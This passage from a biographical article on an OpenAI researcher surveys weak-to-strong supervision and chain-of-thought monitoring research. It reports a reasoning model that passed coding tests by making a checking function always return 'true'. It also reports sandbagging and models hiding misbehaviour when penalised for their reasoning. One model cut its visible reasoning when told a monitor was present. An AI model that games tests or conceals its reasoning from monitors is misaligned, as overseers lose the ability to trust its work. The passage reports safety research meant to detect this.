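PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, so the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling despite the flawed labels.

### What the students learned

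The team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. In almost every test, the student outperformed its supervisor. On 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, but almost nothing when it was tiny.

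The results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to the problem that motivated the work. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses it to score new answers. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that the standard method would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

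The researchers found some ways to improve the results, though none worked in every setting. On the language questions, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt performance when the two models were close in size. On chess, training a chain of models helped, with each model a little larger than the last and labelling examples for the next. This method helped little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

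For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. That raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. They could reach 30 to 40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but they needed the correct answers to find that moment, so they could not use this method with a real superhuman model. The gain from stopping early shows that students learn some of their supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once.

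Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but it also exposes a weakness in the analogy. The large models had seen little text by small models, whereas a future system trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including any errors. It might then give the answer its supervisor expects instead of the best one it knows.

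Burns and colleagues also warned that the tests may have been too easy because the large models' original training data probably included many similar questions. A superhuman system's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text. As a partial check, the team used an old image classifier to supervise a stronger vision model that had been trained without labelled images, and the stronger model again did much better than its supervisor. They did not test whether a reward model trained this way would stay reliable once another model was learning to maximise its score, which is when reward hacking occurs. They called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend them for use.

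*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) later offered a theoretical explanation of the students' success. Its theorem concerns regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of choosing an answer. Under the theorem's assumptions, the student's true error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the student's error measured against the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. Researchers can calculate the misfit without knowing the correct answers, which would be useful where people cannot supply them. But the theorem does not directly cover the classification and chess tasks in the original experiments.

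### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao later led a project to make the inner workings of language models easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still perform a simple task, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well, and the team could trace some of them by hand. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, so the method is unlikely to produce a leading model. Baker is one of the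 six authors and managed Gao during the first part of the project. Baker reports having no other role and declines credit for the research.

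## Monitoring the reasoning of AI models, and Baker's present role

The weak-to-strong experiments were meant to find a way to supervise models whose work people cannot judge. Reasoning models made another way possible, because they write out a chain of thought that a person or a second model can read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has co-written several of Baker's papers on monitoring this reasoning. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 OpenAI researchers saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models.

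### Reward hacking in language models

A reasoning model learns to program partly through reinforcement learning. It writes code, a program tests the code, and the model receives a reward if the tests pass. The model can get the reward by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests, much as the hide-and-seek agents exploited errors in their simulated physics.

In The Neuron's podcast episode *OpenAI Researcher Explains How AI Hides Its Thinking* (2026), Baker described how the team's work on this began. Before a winter break, probably in 2024, Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o, a less capable OpenAI model, read the chain of thought of a frontier model in training. GPT-4o flagged many cases of cheating on coding tasks.

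Baker, Joost Huizinga and co-authors including Pachocki, Leo Gao and David Farhi published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* in March 2025. In one example, a model had to write a program that analyses polynomials. It wrote in its chain of thought that the tests only called a checking function, and that it could make this function always return "true". The tests would then pass even though the program did no analysis.

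A monitor given only the model's actions caught about 60% of the cheating, while one also given the chain of thought caught about 95%. The researchers also found that penalising a model for bad thoughts can hide its misbehaviour without stopping it.

### A joint appeal from rival laboratories

In July 2025, 41 researchers argued for this kind of monitoring in a position paper. Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research were its equal first authors. Baker was one of three equal senior authors, with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. Pachocki was also a co-author.

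*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's reasoning text might reveal what the model is doing. The first is the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only through the tokens already written, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, just as a person doing a long calculation has to write down intermediate results. The second reason is that models often reason in writing even when a task doesn't require it. This habit gives a monitor more to read, but it is less dependable than the constraint imposed by the architecture.

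Neither reason guarantees that monitoring will catch everything. A model might write down harmless reasoning and do the rest internally, and some dangerous actions may take little reasoning at all. Future architectures might also reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues therefore present monitoring as an addition to other safety methods, and warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

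They ask developers to do three things:

1. Develop standard tests of monitorability.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the reports that companies release alongside new models.
3. Take the results into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. According to the paper, however, a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning directly made a model much better behaved. The group made no recommendation on whether users should see the chain of thought, because companies that showed it might feel pressure to make it look good.

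### How to score a monitor

Baker's team took up the first of these requests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They fall into three kinds:

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the task, such as adding a hint | Whether the change affected the model's answer |
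| Process | Choose a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems | Which solution the model used |
| Outcome property | Choose a task where they can reliably detect a behaviour, such as cheating on code | Whether the model behaved that way |

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags nothing also scores 0, although it would be right 95% of the time if only 5% of cases were real. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores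 0.25. Other researchers have since adopted the measure, including in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026).

When misbehaviour is rare, a monitor with a good score may still raise too many false alarms to be useful in practice. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 10,000 tasks. The monitor that scored 0.72 would catch nine of the cheats but also raise 1,998 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much disruption each alarm causes. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the model can easily produce another answer.

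The team measures monitorability instead of the more familiar faithfulness. Faithfulness is how completely the written reasoning reflects the model's internal computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. Its reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it.

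In an intervention test, the hint might have no effect on the model, leaving nothing for the monitor to find. The researchers therefore run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the model gives the hinted answer in 21 runs with the hint and in 6 without, the effect is 21/30 − 6/30 = 0.5. That suggests the hint caused about 15 of the 21 answers, and the model would have given the other six anyway.

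In the December paper, the team kept every problem with an effect above zero. But when a hint does nothing, chance alone produces a positive effect about half the time. Guan and colleagues, with Baker as last author, corrected this in April 2026 by splitting the runs at random. They use 18 of each 30 runs to decide whether the effect is real, and the other 12 to calculate the score. To pass, the effect must exceed 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. If the model gave the hinted answer in 12 of 18 runs with the hint and 3 of 18 without it, the problem would pass, since the effect is 0.50 and the threshold is about 0.28. If it did so in 6 runs with the hint and 4 without, the problem would fail, with an effect of 0.11 and a threshold of about 0.29. The score comes from separate runs because a problem can pass by luck, and reusing the lucky runs would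 inflate the score.

The correction changed one finding. During a large reinforcement learning run, monitorability had appeared to fall on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). With the new method, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report a score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the apparent decline was noise.

### What made models easier to monitor

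In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also compared its models with three from other developers (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model) and judged most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

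The team also tested whether more training makes reasoning harder to read. Across two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. That was reassuring, but two runs could not show what would happen at a much larger scale.

To study pretraining, a language model's initial training on text, the team built a series of models using amounts of computing power that varied by a factor of 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who chose the small model would need more computing power for each answer and might lose a little ability. The team called these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because they trained each model only once and one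 of the middle sizes did not fit the trend.

Monitors can also get more information from a model by asking it follow-up questions. The researchers asked, for instance, whether the model had used a hint, and let the monitor read the new chain of thought. This helped most when the model's original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor only the model's reply helped less, which suggests that the models were less open in their replies than in their reasoning. The team called these results preliminary.

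Korbak later joined OpenAI and worked with Baker, Micah Carroll and Ian Kivlichan on *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. This March 2026 OpenAI study found that reasoning models of the time could do little to shape their reasoning text when asked.

### Baker's views in January 2026

In the interview with The Neuron, published on January 23, 2026, Baker argued that developers should not reward or penalize a model for how its reasoning looks. The reasoning is informative because training rewards only the final result and leaves the model free to think whatever helps it get there. Once a developer rewards reasoning for its appearance, an innocent chain of thought is no longer reliable evidence that the model is behaving well.

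OpenAI has a softer version of this rule. It aims to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought, according to Guan and colleagues. Even that takes care to follow, since OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training. It investigated and concluded that the mistake had probably not had much effect on the models' monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised.

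Baker did not expect monitoring alone to make AI safe and wanted several layers of protection, so that one could catch problems another missed. OpenAI likewise treats monitoring as a complement to methods that examine a model's internal workings.

Baker gave qualified support to paying a "monitorability tax", which means accepting a somewhat less capable or more expensive model in return for reasoning that people can check. The December results make this tradeoff seem manageable, but they don't include the time a user waits while a small model reasons. Competition could also make the tradeoff hard to sustain, since a company that accepts it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

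Baker also gave a personal view of open-source AI and its safety risks. Open models are hard to monitor because anyone can download and run them without a monitor, or train them further in ways that change how they reason. A developer's promise to leave the chain of thought alone doesn't bind the people who use its open models.

### Reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Within a year of the December 2025 results, the outlook for monitoring had worsened. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published on September 3, 2026, devotes a long chapter to monitorability and reports a "substantial decrease" in it compared with earlier models, as Gizmodo noted. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one test, Astra could shorten its reasoning disproportionately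 when told that a monitor was present.

OpenAI had followed the position paper's advice to publish such results, and had also added them to the system cards of several older models. It released Astra anyway and monitored all outside use in which the model operates tools, which it said took significant computing power. OpenAI was using that power to watch a model whose reasoning had become harder to read, which differs from the monitorability tax Baker had discussed, where a developer accepts a sacrifice to make a model's reasoning easier to read.

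The release started a public argument, and several of the people involved had signed the 2025 paper. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki, whose company had built the model, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10, 2026, examines what makes a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control the chain of thought they write. Models solved more problems without one when their original training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training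 on text produced by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning.

These results weaken the position paper's argument from necessity. A transformer still has to write down its steps when the series is long enough, but as models improve they can do more before they need to write anything. The findings on reinforcement learning also make it less likely that the stable results of 2025 hold generally. OpenAI called both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. It still concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

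Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion. AISI tests frontier models before their release, and in December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's summary of the work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes models that solve increasingly hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. AISI also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace the chain of thought.

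Baker's hope that developers could keep reasoning readable by not putting direct pressure on it now looks too optimistic, because the November study suggests that ordinary progress in training can also make models lose monitorability. The case for several layers of protection is now stronger, but the layers that would have to replace reasoning monitoring are not ready.

### Present role

In the January 2026 interview, Baker spoke of running a team at OpenAI, and The Neuron gave Baker's title as research scientist. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI released most of the team's test data and the code for its score so that other developers could report results in the same way. Baker is listed last among the 12 authors on the accompanying post, directly after Pachocki. In machine learning, the last author is usually a senior researcher who directed the work.

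Baker is not one of the November study's 15 authors. This does not show that Baker had left OpenAI, since only two of Baker's 11 co-authors on the April post, Pachocki and Carroll, are listed on the study. Korbak is also an author, with a note that the work was done "while at OpenAI".
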